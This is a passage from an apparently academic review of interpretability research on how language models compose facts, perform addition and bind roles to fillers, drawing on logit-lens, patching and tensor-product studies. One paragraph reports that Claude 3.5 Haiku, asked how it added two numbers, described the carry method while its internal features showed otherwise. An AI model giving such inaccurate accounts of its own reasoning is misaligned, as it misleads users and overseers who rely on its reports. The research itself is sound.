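In the experiments with invented words, researchers inferred a model's method from its outputs. Two-step tasks allow a more direct check, because researchers can look for the first step's result inside the network. To give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, a model could first identify the director, Martin Scorsese, and then recall that he was born in 1942. It could also go straight from the title to the year, without representing the director.

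If f maps a film to its director and g maps a person to their birth year, then the birth year of film x's director is g(f(x)), and f(x) is the intermediate variable. A model that computes f(x) can apply the same g to every film's director, as the abstract-structure account requires, whereas a model that has only stored pairs of films and years needs a separate pair for each film. Chang and colleagues found intermediate variables in small networks trained on artificial two-hop tasks, but a large pretrained model may have already seen many of the combined answers in training.

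### Knowing both steps but not the answer

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built 18 two-step tasks. Three ask for a word's antonym translated into another language, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". Nine combine two facts, such as the country where a landmark stands and that country's capital. The rest involve numbers, spelling or colours. Each prompt contained ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input, and did not explain the task.

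The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those where it gets each step right separately. Press and colleagues described it in 2022 for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For the version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, Khandelwal and Pavlick found gaps between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. They compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

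| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gains from increasing model size shrank, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI has not disclosed how o4-mini works, so written reasoning may not account for all of its advantage.

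Part of the gap may arise because models fail to recognise the task. A model given ten film titles, each with a year, has to infer that the years are the directors' birth years. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

### Reading the layers as words

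To find out how models reach their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. At each token position, every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix after an earlier layer:

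scores after layer l = W · h_l

where h_l is the vector at that point. If "authentic" gets the top score after a middle layer, the vector there already points towards that word, even though the model goes on to output "auténtico".

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this signal by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top-scoring token, 1/2 for the second, and so on. For each example, they took the intermediate result's highest reciprocal rank at any layer. If a task also worked in the other order, such as translating a word first and then finding its opposite, they counted either intermediate result. They included only examples in which the model got both steps and the composed task right. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 12 tasks had enough such examples.

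The logit lens can miss an intermediate result, as it did in Chang and colleagues' networks. It can also detect a word that later layers do not use.

### Compositional and direct processing

In the antonym tasks, the antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers before its translation did. In the film task, the birth year appeared without any trace of the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct, or idiomatic, processing.

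In 82% of examples, the intermediate result was either prominent, ranking first or second at some layer, or never reached the top ten. Nearly every antonym-to-Spanish example showed the intermediate word, while almost no film example showed the director. Tasks of the same form could also differ. When the model had to add a number and double the result, the signal for the intermediate sum depended on whether the number added was 10 or 100.

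Accuracy correlated only weakly with the type of processing, with an r² of 0.22 across tasks. Intermediate results also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong, so the model can compute f(x) and still fail to reach g(f(x)). It can also reach g(f(x)) when no f(x) is visible.

The geometry of the model's word vectors was a better predictor. In word2vec, adding one fixed vector to a country's vector often leads close to its capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a fixed vector t could do the same for an entire two-step task:

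input vector of x + t ≈ output vector of g(f(x))

They fitted t on 100 examples per task and measured how closely the result pointed towards the right answer on the remaining examples. The better a task fitted this pattern, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75.

This correlation rests on only 12 tasks, three of which are the antonym task in different languages. It fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with another decoding method, which inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated tokens and uses the model's output as the decoding. The measure of geometry may also partly reflect how similar the answers are. Birth years begin with a few similar tokens, so one fixed vector can point close to all these tokens without distinguishing one film from another. Consistent with this, the geometry of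 the second step alone, which has the same answers, predicted the type of processing fairly well (r² = 0.51), while that of the first step did not (r² = 0.02).

### Does the model use the intermediate result?

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. Suppose the vector comes from a run that finds the German antonym of "excessive" and is copied into a run that finds the Spanish antonym of "bogus". If the vector encodes the intermediate word "insufficient", the second run's output should shift from "auténtico" towards the Spanish for "insufficient".

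On average, the original answer's score fell by 0.95, while the scores of the new antonym's Spanish and German translations rose by 0.20 and 0.24. So the copied vector carried the new antonym and some information about the other task, but it disrupted the original calculation much more than it redirected it. The effects were smaller in two tasks about companies, though they were larger in examples with a visible intermediate result than in those without one. In the number tasks, the copied vector seemed mainly to carry the other run's final answer.

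The causal test supports compositional processing in the antonym tasks. In the film task, the missing signal does not prove that the model skips the director, because Llama 3 splits a year such as 1942 into two tokens, "194" and "2", and the analysis covers only the positions before "194". The model might estimate the decade from the film and use the director only to choose the last digit.

Direct processing need not mean recalling a stored pair. A model could instead add the same vector to every input, which is a general operation even if the particular facts have to come from somewhere else. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether compositional processing generalises better to new inputs, which is where the two accounts differ most.

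### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In arithmetic, too, researchers have explained the same correct answers in different ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 solve problems with two numbers. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

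Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of certain answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. For 36 + 59, one such neuron might raise the scores of answers from 90 to 100, another might raise those of odd answers, and a third might raise those of multiples of 5. No single neuron identifies 95, but it is the only answer whose score all three raise.

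About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for Llama 3 8B to solve most of the problems it had solved before. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons by type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit that heuristic's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from other heuristics.

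On average, the problems the model got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The errors therefore did not come from a shortage of heuristics. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training and did not replace an earlier method.

These experiments show that the neurons affect the model's answers, but not that the heuristics are unrelated to one another. If the neurons all used different parts of one organised code for numbers, each would still respond to certain ranges or remainders, and removing it would still cause errors on the problems it responds to.

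### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, of which GPT-J solved 80.5% and Llama 98%. The vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by

[ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

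The first entry increases linearly with the number, and each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. Combining the linear entry with one of these circles gives a helix.

To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each circle, as one adds hours on a clock. For 36 + 59:

| Numbers per turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Meaning |
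|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part separates 95 from 195. Numbers less than 100 apart have different positions on the largest circle, but neighbouring numbers lie very close together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a one-layer network that adds numbers on a clock. On one circle, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score nearly as high as the right answer, 13, so the network uses several circles at once. If the four circles above had equal weight and each gave a candidate answer c the score cos(2π(c − 95)/T), 95 would score 4 in total and 94 only 1.1. But 85 would score 3.8, so a noisy version of this method should often be wrong by exactly ten.

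Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number and inserting a vector for the right one. The original vector raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, while a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore preserves most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

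In GPT-J, attention mostly in layers 9 to 14 copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that builds the new helix. They suspect that it uses an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

Neurons that each recognise certain pairs of numbers could also turn two helices into a third. The evidence for a general procedure is therefore strong for the inputs and the sum, but weak for the step between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that a model may use this procedure together with others. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

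### Addition along parallel pathways

Also in 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons, and tracked how the features influenced each other.

They found two main pathways. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and includes a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and favours answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

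Changing the features in Claude itself mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91 instead of the expected 92, which would end in 2, as 6 + 6 does.

A neuron-like unit needs an intermediate step like this because it cannot recognise a sum directly from its two inputs. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because together those two problems contain the same four inputs, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5.

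### Are the three explanations rivals?

The three explanations have much in common. The rough pathway corresponds to the straight line and the largest circle of the helix, and the last-digit pathway to the circle with ten numbers. A neuron that favours answers between 90 and 100 could be responding to one section of the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of the same four periods, and this description preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

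Researchers disagree about how general the central step in addition is. Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic features are only part of a larger collection of memorised rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think the helix underlies one procedure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic accounts, and presents its layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B as a link between them. Evidence from Claude cannot establish how GPT-J adds, since the two models may add differently.

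A memorised table can still be part of a general method. A table of only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, combined with an estimate of size, can serve all 10,000 sums. Claude also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps it predict the year 1995, apparently because the volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore applies the same stored fragment in contexts that have little else in common. Favero and colleagues' diffusion models similarly memorised pairs of letters and then reused them through general categories.

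*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a clearer case of an intermediate variable in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes the ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to 2, for February, rather than adding directly on a cycle of twelve. It uses the same addition mechanism, which includes a set of just 28 neurons, for cycles of 7 and 24. Llama thus performs a general operation and then adapts the result to the topic, although nobody has shown that other models do the same.

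### Recalling two facts in a row

Addition suits this kind of reuse because its rules cover all numbers. But facts have to be learned one at a time, and a model can learn the combined fact as well as its parts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" can answer correctly without recalling the year or the Olympics. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

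A model can compute an intermediate step and use a shortcut around it in the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin", but so did a direct link from Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model can therefore apply "capital of" to a state that did not come from the prompt.

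Testing models with invented facts excludes shortcuts more reliably. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. A general procedure for passing on an intermediate result should work in both cases. The results may differ because real people and places occur in many facts, which could give the model a representation that a second lookup can use.

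Larger models do better on real facts. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported results on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, since he died at 86). Without writing out their reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, so memorised links cannot easily explain the correct answers.

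### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difficulty lies in combining facts or in recalling them. They built chains of one to six real facts and tested open models with written reasoning turned off. In the memory condition, they used only chains whose individual facts the model knew. In the prompt condition, they supplied the facts, gave every person and place an invented name, and added 16 other chains as decoys.

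The tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt contained the facts, but only 37–64% when they had to recall the facts from memory. Accuracy fell on longer chains in both conditions. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 99% of three-step questions correctly but only 29% of six-step ones. From memory, no model exceeded 12% once a chain had four steps.

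The perfect score with invented names is good evidence for the abstract-structure account. The models had no stored facts about these people and places, so they must have followed the links in the prompt. Their ability to do this has clear limits, even when the prompt contains all the information. Detkov and colleagues also gave the three models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two connections from a given start. The models succeeded in only 9–40% of cases, while random guessing would succeed in about 14%. Unlike a chain, such a network branches, and the model has to rule out points it can reach in one step.

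Combining facts in a prompt also seems to require a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them two-step questions in seven short sentences. Only the largest transformers beat the 33% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. *Think Fast* (2026), however, reports that the most capable models can reliably follow five or six steps in a lookup test without written reasoning.

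Combining facts from memory may be harder than combining facts in a prompt because of the order of a network's layers. The model has to find the intermediate result early enough for a later layer to recall the second fact. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, who found that models resolve the two steps at different layers. They proposed correcting failures by copying a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gives the model another chance to use the intermediate result. This is less of a problem for facts in a prompt, because attention can reach the text from any layer.

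### Writing the intermediate step down

When a model writes "Martin Scorsese" before it gives the year, the name becomes part of its input. The second lookup can then start from the first layer, so the model answers two one-step questions, as Chang and colleagues' networks did after chain-of-thought training. The models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* could combine invented facts only when they wrote out their reasoning.

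*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) estimates how much this saves. For N entities and R relations, such as "director of" and "birth year of", its constructions for answering k-step questions without written reasoning need vectors whose size grows as

Rᵏ · log N

or else a very wide layer, whose width grows as N · R. With written reasoning, a single-layer transformer needs vectors whose size grows only as R · log N + k. A plausible reading is that without an intermediate result, the network has to treat every sequence of relations as a relation of its own. Ten relations form 100 sequences of two and 1,000 sequences of three. With written steps, the network only needs the original ten. Small trained networks showed the predicted advantage for written steps.

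A model may not need to write out the intermediate result as visible text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a model to produce intermediate states while it processes a question, and nearly matched the accuracy of written reasoning on two-step questions. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) passed the intermediate entity as an input token to a second round of processing. Small networks then answered questions about intermediate entities that had never appeared in a two-step training example, but their accuracy later declined when they had to predict every token instead of only the answer.

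Success on a composed task is weaker evidence that a model computes the intermediate steps internally when the model writes out its reasoning. A model that has stored only single facts can answer a new two-step question by writing down the first result and using it to look up the second. It needs a general procedure for choosing the next step, but no layer has to pass an unwritten intermediate result to another.

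An explanation written after the answer is even weaker evidence, because it cannot have helped produce that answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But the features that produced its answer formed the same parallel pathways as before.

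## Do language models represent roles and variables separately from their content?

The intermediate results of two-step tasks are single values, such as a director's name or a sum, but to represent "John loves Mary", a model must keep track of two people and which one loves the other. On the abstract-structure account, the model has a variable for the agent, and John is its current value. Researchers can test for this variable, because the network should encode the agent role in the same way whoever fills it, and changing the variable should change the output to match. On the mix-and-match account, the network may have an unrelated code for each pairing, like the John-agent feature in Fodor and Pylyshyn's footnote.

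### How vectors can keep roles and fillers apart

If a network represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, it loses the word order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same vector. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation, in which every filler and every role has its own vector. Multiplying each number in a filler's vector by each number in its role's vector gives a matrix that binds the two. The sum of these matrices represents the whole sentence.

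Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). These numbers are arbitrary, and the example leaves out the verb because both sentences share it. A slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Agent | Patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 4, −2 / 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 3, 3 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

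The left column of both sums is (4, 3), which is John plus Mary. The right column is (−2, 1) for one sentence and (2, −1) for the other, so it shows who loves whom.

A procedure called unbinding recovers the agent. It multiplies the matrix by a vector whose product with the agent role is 1 and whose product with the patient role is 0. Here that vector is (½, ½). For "John loves Mary", the result is

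(4 × ½ − 2 × ½, 3 × ½ + 1 × ½) = (1, 2)

which is John. The same calculation on "Mary loves John" gives (3, 1), which is Mary. Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a combination of the others. A third role, for the verb, would therefore need role vectors with at least three numbers.

The system uses the same vector for John in every role, so it needs fewer vectors. With 300 nouns and 12 positions, it needs 312, while a system with a separate vector for each noun-position pair needs 3,600.

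Researchers look for vectors in ordinary language models that have the same geometry as tensor products, perhaps after a linear transformation that stretches or rotates it. They don't expect the models to calculate the tensor products themselves.

### Rules over arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama 3 70B using a task in which the words give no clue to the answer. The model sees two examples of a rule and completes a third. Under the ABA rule, a prompt might be "sofa cloud sofa, pencil river pencil, lemon tiger", and the answer is "lemon". Under the ABB rule, the examples would be "sofa cloud cloud" and "pencil river river", and the answer "tiger". They drew the words at random from the model's vocabulary, so the model is very unlikely to have stored these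 triples. It got 95% of the answers right.

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of head that together solve the task:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the third word of each example. They attend to the earlier word that matches it and pass on that word's position in the example. The third word thus gets the label A or B.
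- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third word of each example and use its label to predict which label comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word that has this label in the unfinished example and pass it to the output.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the early and middle heads carry labels rather than words by copying the heads' outputs from one prompt into another. "Sofa cloud sofa" (ABA) and "cloud sofa sofa" (ABB) both end in "sofa", but the label of the last word is A in the first and B in the second. The unfinished examples were "lemon tiger" under ABA and "tiger lemon" under ABB, so "lemon" was the right answer to both prompts. If the heads carried only words, copying their outputs should not have favoured a different answer. Copying B into the ABA prompt shifted the model from "lemon" towards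 "tiger", as expected if the heads carry labels.

The attention patterns also matched the proposed stages. When Yang and colleagues switched off the most influential heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control test, they had to switch off almost all heads before this happened. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the control heads were those with the least influence on the task.

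The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Scores for the two types hardly correlated (r = 0.13), so copying word sequences does not explain the result. This is strong evidence for the abstract-structure account, although the rule only requires detecting which word repeats.

The labels were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads retained some information about the particular words. In later tests of 13 models, the researchers found similar mechanisms in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

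### What makes the variables emerge

Small models can also learn abstract templates. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that two layers are enough. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out which conditions matter. Most had the size and design of GPT-2 small, and each prompt contained one complete example and one unfinished one.

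To measure the variable, Li and Webb averaged the network's activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. They then intervened on a new prompt by adding the difference between the two averages to its activations. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

| Condition varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
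|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Share of words that appear in only one role | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The experiment on single-role words is the most informative. If each word appears only as A or only as B in training, a network can identify the rule from the third word without comparing it with the others. Networks trained this way were almost perfect on ordinary test prompts but had no variable that the intervention could change. With a vocabulary of 100 words, they also failed when the words' roles were swapped. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed that test even when every training word had only one role.

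The other rows are less clear. Networks trained on very few prompts solved no new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The ten rules used patterns of five words, while the two rules used patterns of three, so the number of rules was not the only change. With 50 or 100 words, the networks first learned a statistical shortcut and developed the variable only after much longer training. A far smaller network with two layers seems to have skipped the shortcut stage, since its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy first reached 95%.

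Architecture had little effect on flip rates. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that might help with variables, and flip rates stayed at 90–100%. A plain network without attention also reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to solve the task.

They found a similar effect of diversity when a network had to bind attributes to names, as in completing "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and close to 100% with larger ones.

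Models thus seem more likely to learn a variable when their training set is varied, because word-specific shortcuts become less useful. Sethi and colleagues' image models similarly had to be trained on a shape in several colours before they treated colour and shape as independent. However, the small transformers reproduced only the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the rule differently, using a rotation that moves the right word into the part of the vector that determines the output. Their variable also had only two values in the main task, so these experiments do not show how networks come to represent something as complex as a sentence.

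### Squares and pieces in OthelloGPT

A board game has many more roles, one for each square. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on 20 million Othello transcripts to predict legal moves. It receives only lists of moves, not the board. Earlier researchers nevertheless found that linear probes could read from its activations whether each square was empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent. With three possible states for each of the 64 squares, this gave 192 directions. These could be unrelated, or each could combine a representation of the square with a representation of its state.

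Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. The probe converts the network's activations into a binding matrix B and scores each possible pairing by

score = rᵀ B f

This probe identified the states with 99% accuracy, the same as the separate probes, but used 58% as many parameters. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the separate probes to the same size, those probes' accuracy fell to 85%.

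A tensor product probe can reach high accuracy even if OthelloGPT itself does not separate squares from states, because the probe can supply that structure. Lee and colleagues showed this with artificial activations that gave every pairing of a square and a state its own random code. The probe reached 99% accuracy on these too.

The interventions also leave open whether the network stores squares and states separately. Lee and colleagues changed the state of one or more squares in the activations and checked whether the network then predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. Interventions with the tensor product probe produced almost no errors, but so did those with the separate probes. The network therefore uses the information about the board, but it could store that information either way. Lee and colleagues also tried many intervention strengths on each test position, which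 makes a low error count easier to achieve.

The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence of shared structure. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Distance in rows and columns between squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% for the random codes. OthelloGPT's activations thus reflect the layout of the board, which a set of unrelated codes would not. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model represents the board in tensor product form.

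### Subjects, verbs and objects

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, worked in the opposite direction, from roles and fillers to activations. They built sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. For each sentence, a tensor product encoder receives three words, each paired with its role as subject, verb or object. It learns filler vectors, role vectors and a linear transformation that together reproduce the network's own vector for the sentence as closely as possible.

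The encoders explained more than 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models, which are networks trained to turn a text into a single vector. For three language models, the encoders explained more than 60% of the variance in the vector at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence is available.

To test whether the models use this structure, Zhang and McCoy gave them prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the correct completion is "actor". Ordinary activation patching would replace an activation with one from a run where the subject is "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change to the activation from the encoder's vectors for "actor" and "linguist". Across all layers and positions, the calculated changes had almost identical effects to ordinary patching, with correlations of at least 0.9998.

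The encoder's vectors therefore capture a difference that affects the model's answer. But this doesn't show that the representations of "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object have anything in common. In the patching experiment, each filler vector had 128 numbers for only 82 different words, which is enough for the encoder to learn a separate, unrelated code for every pairing of a word with a role. Such an encoder could still fit well and the intervention could still succeed, so these results don't distinguish a role that accepts any filler from a list of stored pairs.

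Zhang and McCoy found some further evidence of sharing. They used the encoder to construct probes for the subject and the object from the same set of filler vectors. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained separately for each role. In an exploratory test, the encoders also worked for pairings missing from the data used to fit them.

### Replacing a model's activations with a formula

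McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made the largest test of this idea. Their method, DISCOVER, fits the same kind of formula:

vector = W · (sum of all filler–role products) + b

where W and b define the linear transformation. They then replace the network's own vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

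The first experiments used small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best formula described each letter's position from both ends, for example as first from the left and fourth from the right. Given vectors from this formula, the networks produced the right list at least 97% of the time on average for every combination of design and task.

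Two controls show that this success does not come from flexibility alone. A formula that defined each letter's role by its neighbours did worse, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a formula that ignored position worked well, as it should, because the original order does not affect the sorted result.

They also fitted formulas to the vectors at the full stop in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. For simple sentences, a formula with subject, verb and object as roles worked perfectly. For more complex sentences, positions counted from both ends worked much better than grammatical roles, which suggests that these vectors mainly encode word order. A newly trained network reconstructed the sentences from the vectors, so the language models might not use this structure.

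McCoy and colleagues therefore also had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, produce the answers itself. It solved arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predicted the output of computer code, and turned sentences into passives, questions or the present tense. For each task, they replaced, in every layer, the activations for the variable part of the input. When they used the best formula for the replacements, accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

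The best formula used roles that the researchers had defined for each task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in the list called x". A program worked out these roles from the input, which did part of the analysis that GPT-OSS would normally have to do. McCoy and colleagues point out that a formula can contain more information than the network's own vectors. The successful replacement shows that GPT-OSS can work with these structured vectors, but not how it produces such structure or whether it needs every role in the formula.

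### Changing one role or filler

If a sentence's vector is a sum of pairings of roles with their content, an experimenter can subtract one pairing and add another. McCoy and colleagues replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 by changing only GPT-OSS's activations, which should change its answer from −14 to −34. Changes of this kind succeeded about 98% of the time.

They could also move a word to another role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as if the economists were polite. When the task was to change the tense, such changes worked in 98% of cases for adjectives and 96% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause sometimes required its verb to change from singular to plural. Across 31 types of change in all six tasks, the average success rate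 was 90%.

McCoy and colleagues could usually replace a word by changing only the activations at that word, but to move a word to another role, they generally had to change the activations at other words too. GPT-OSS thus seems to spread information about structure over much of the sentence, which could be why a probe that examines one position misses some of it.

### Pairings left out of the fit

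These interventions would still work if GPT-OSS had a separate code for each pairing. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when fitting the formula. In the experiments with letters, for instance, the fitting data never had C in third place. The formula had to predict the vector for C in third place from C in other places and other letters in third place. This prediction can succeed only if the network builds the pairing from shared parts.

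They compared the results with a strict baseline. Suppose a list contains three letters in positions withheld from the fit. A formula that encodes which letters are present, but cannot bind them to new positions, can place the other letters correctly and has to order these three at random. It would be right one time in 3! = 6, or one time in n! for n such letters.

The formulas clearly beat this baseline for nearly all the letter networks and for the full stops in all seven language models. For GPT-OSS, they beat it on every task except arithmetic. This is the best evidence in these studies that language models represent roles separately from fillers, because such predictions would be impossible if the models used a list of unrelated codes.

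However, McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairings only from the formula, and the networks had seen them, or could have, during training. A network might organise its vectors systematically for familiar pairings and still fail on a new one. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is said to lie close to "queen". If the training text had never contained "queen", word2vec would have no sensible vector for it, even if its other vectors were well organised. They suggest that this may explain why networks with compositional representations often generalise poorly. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, for example, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

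The formulas also fit too imperfectly for GPT-OSS to be an exact symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems rather than implement them exactly. The full-stop experiment supports this view. The network trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors was right 71% of the time with the real vectors, but 96% of the time with those produced by the formula. The formula apparently gave a cleaner version of a structure that the real vectors contain only approximately.

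### Effects of probability and content

If a model applied a rule to variables perfectly, its accuracy would not depend on how common the content was. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models' accuracy does depend on this, because they learn by predicting text from the internet. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a single right answer that doesn't depend on probability. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

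| Task | What differed | Accuracy, more common | Accuracy, less common |
|---|---|---|---|
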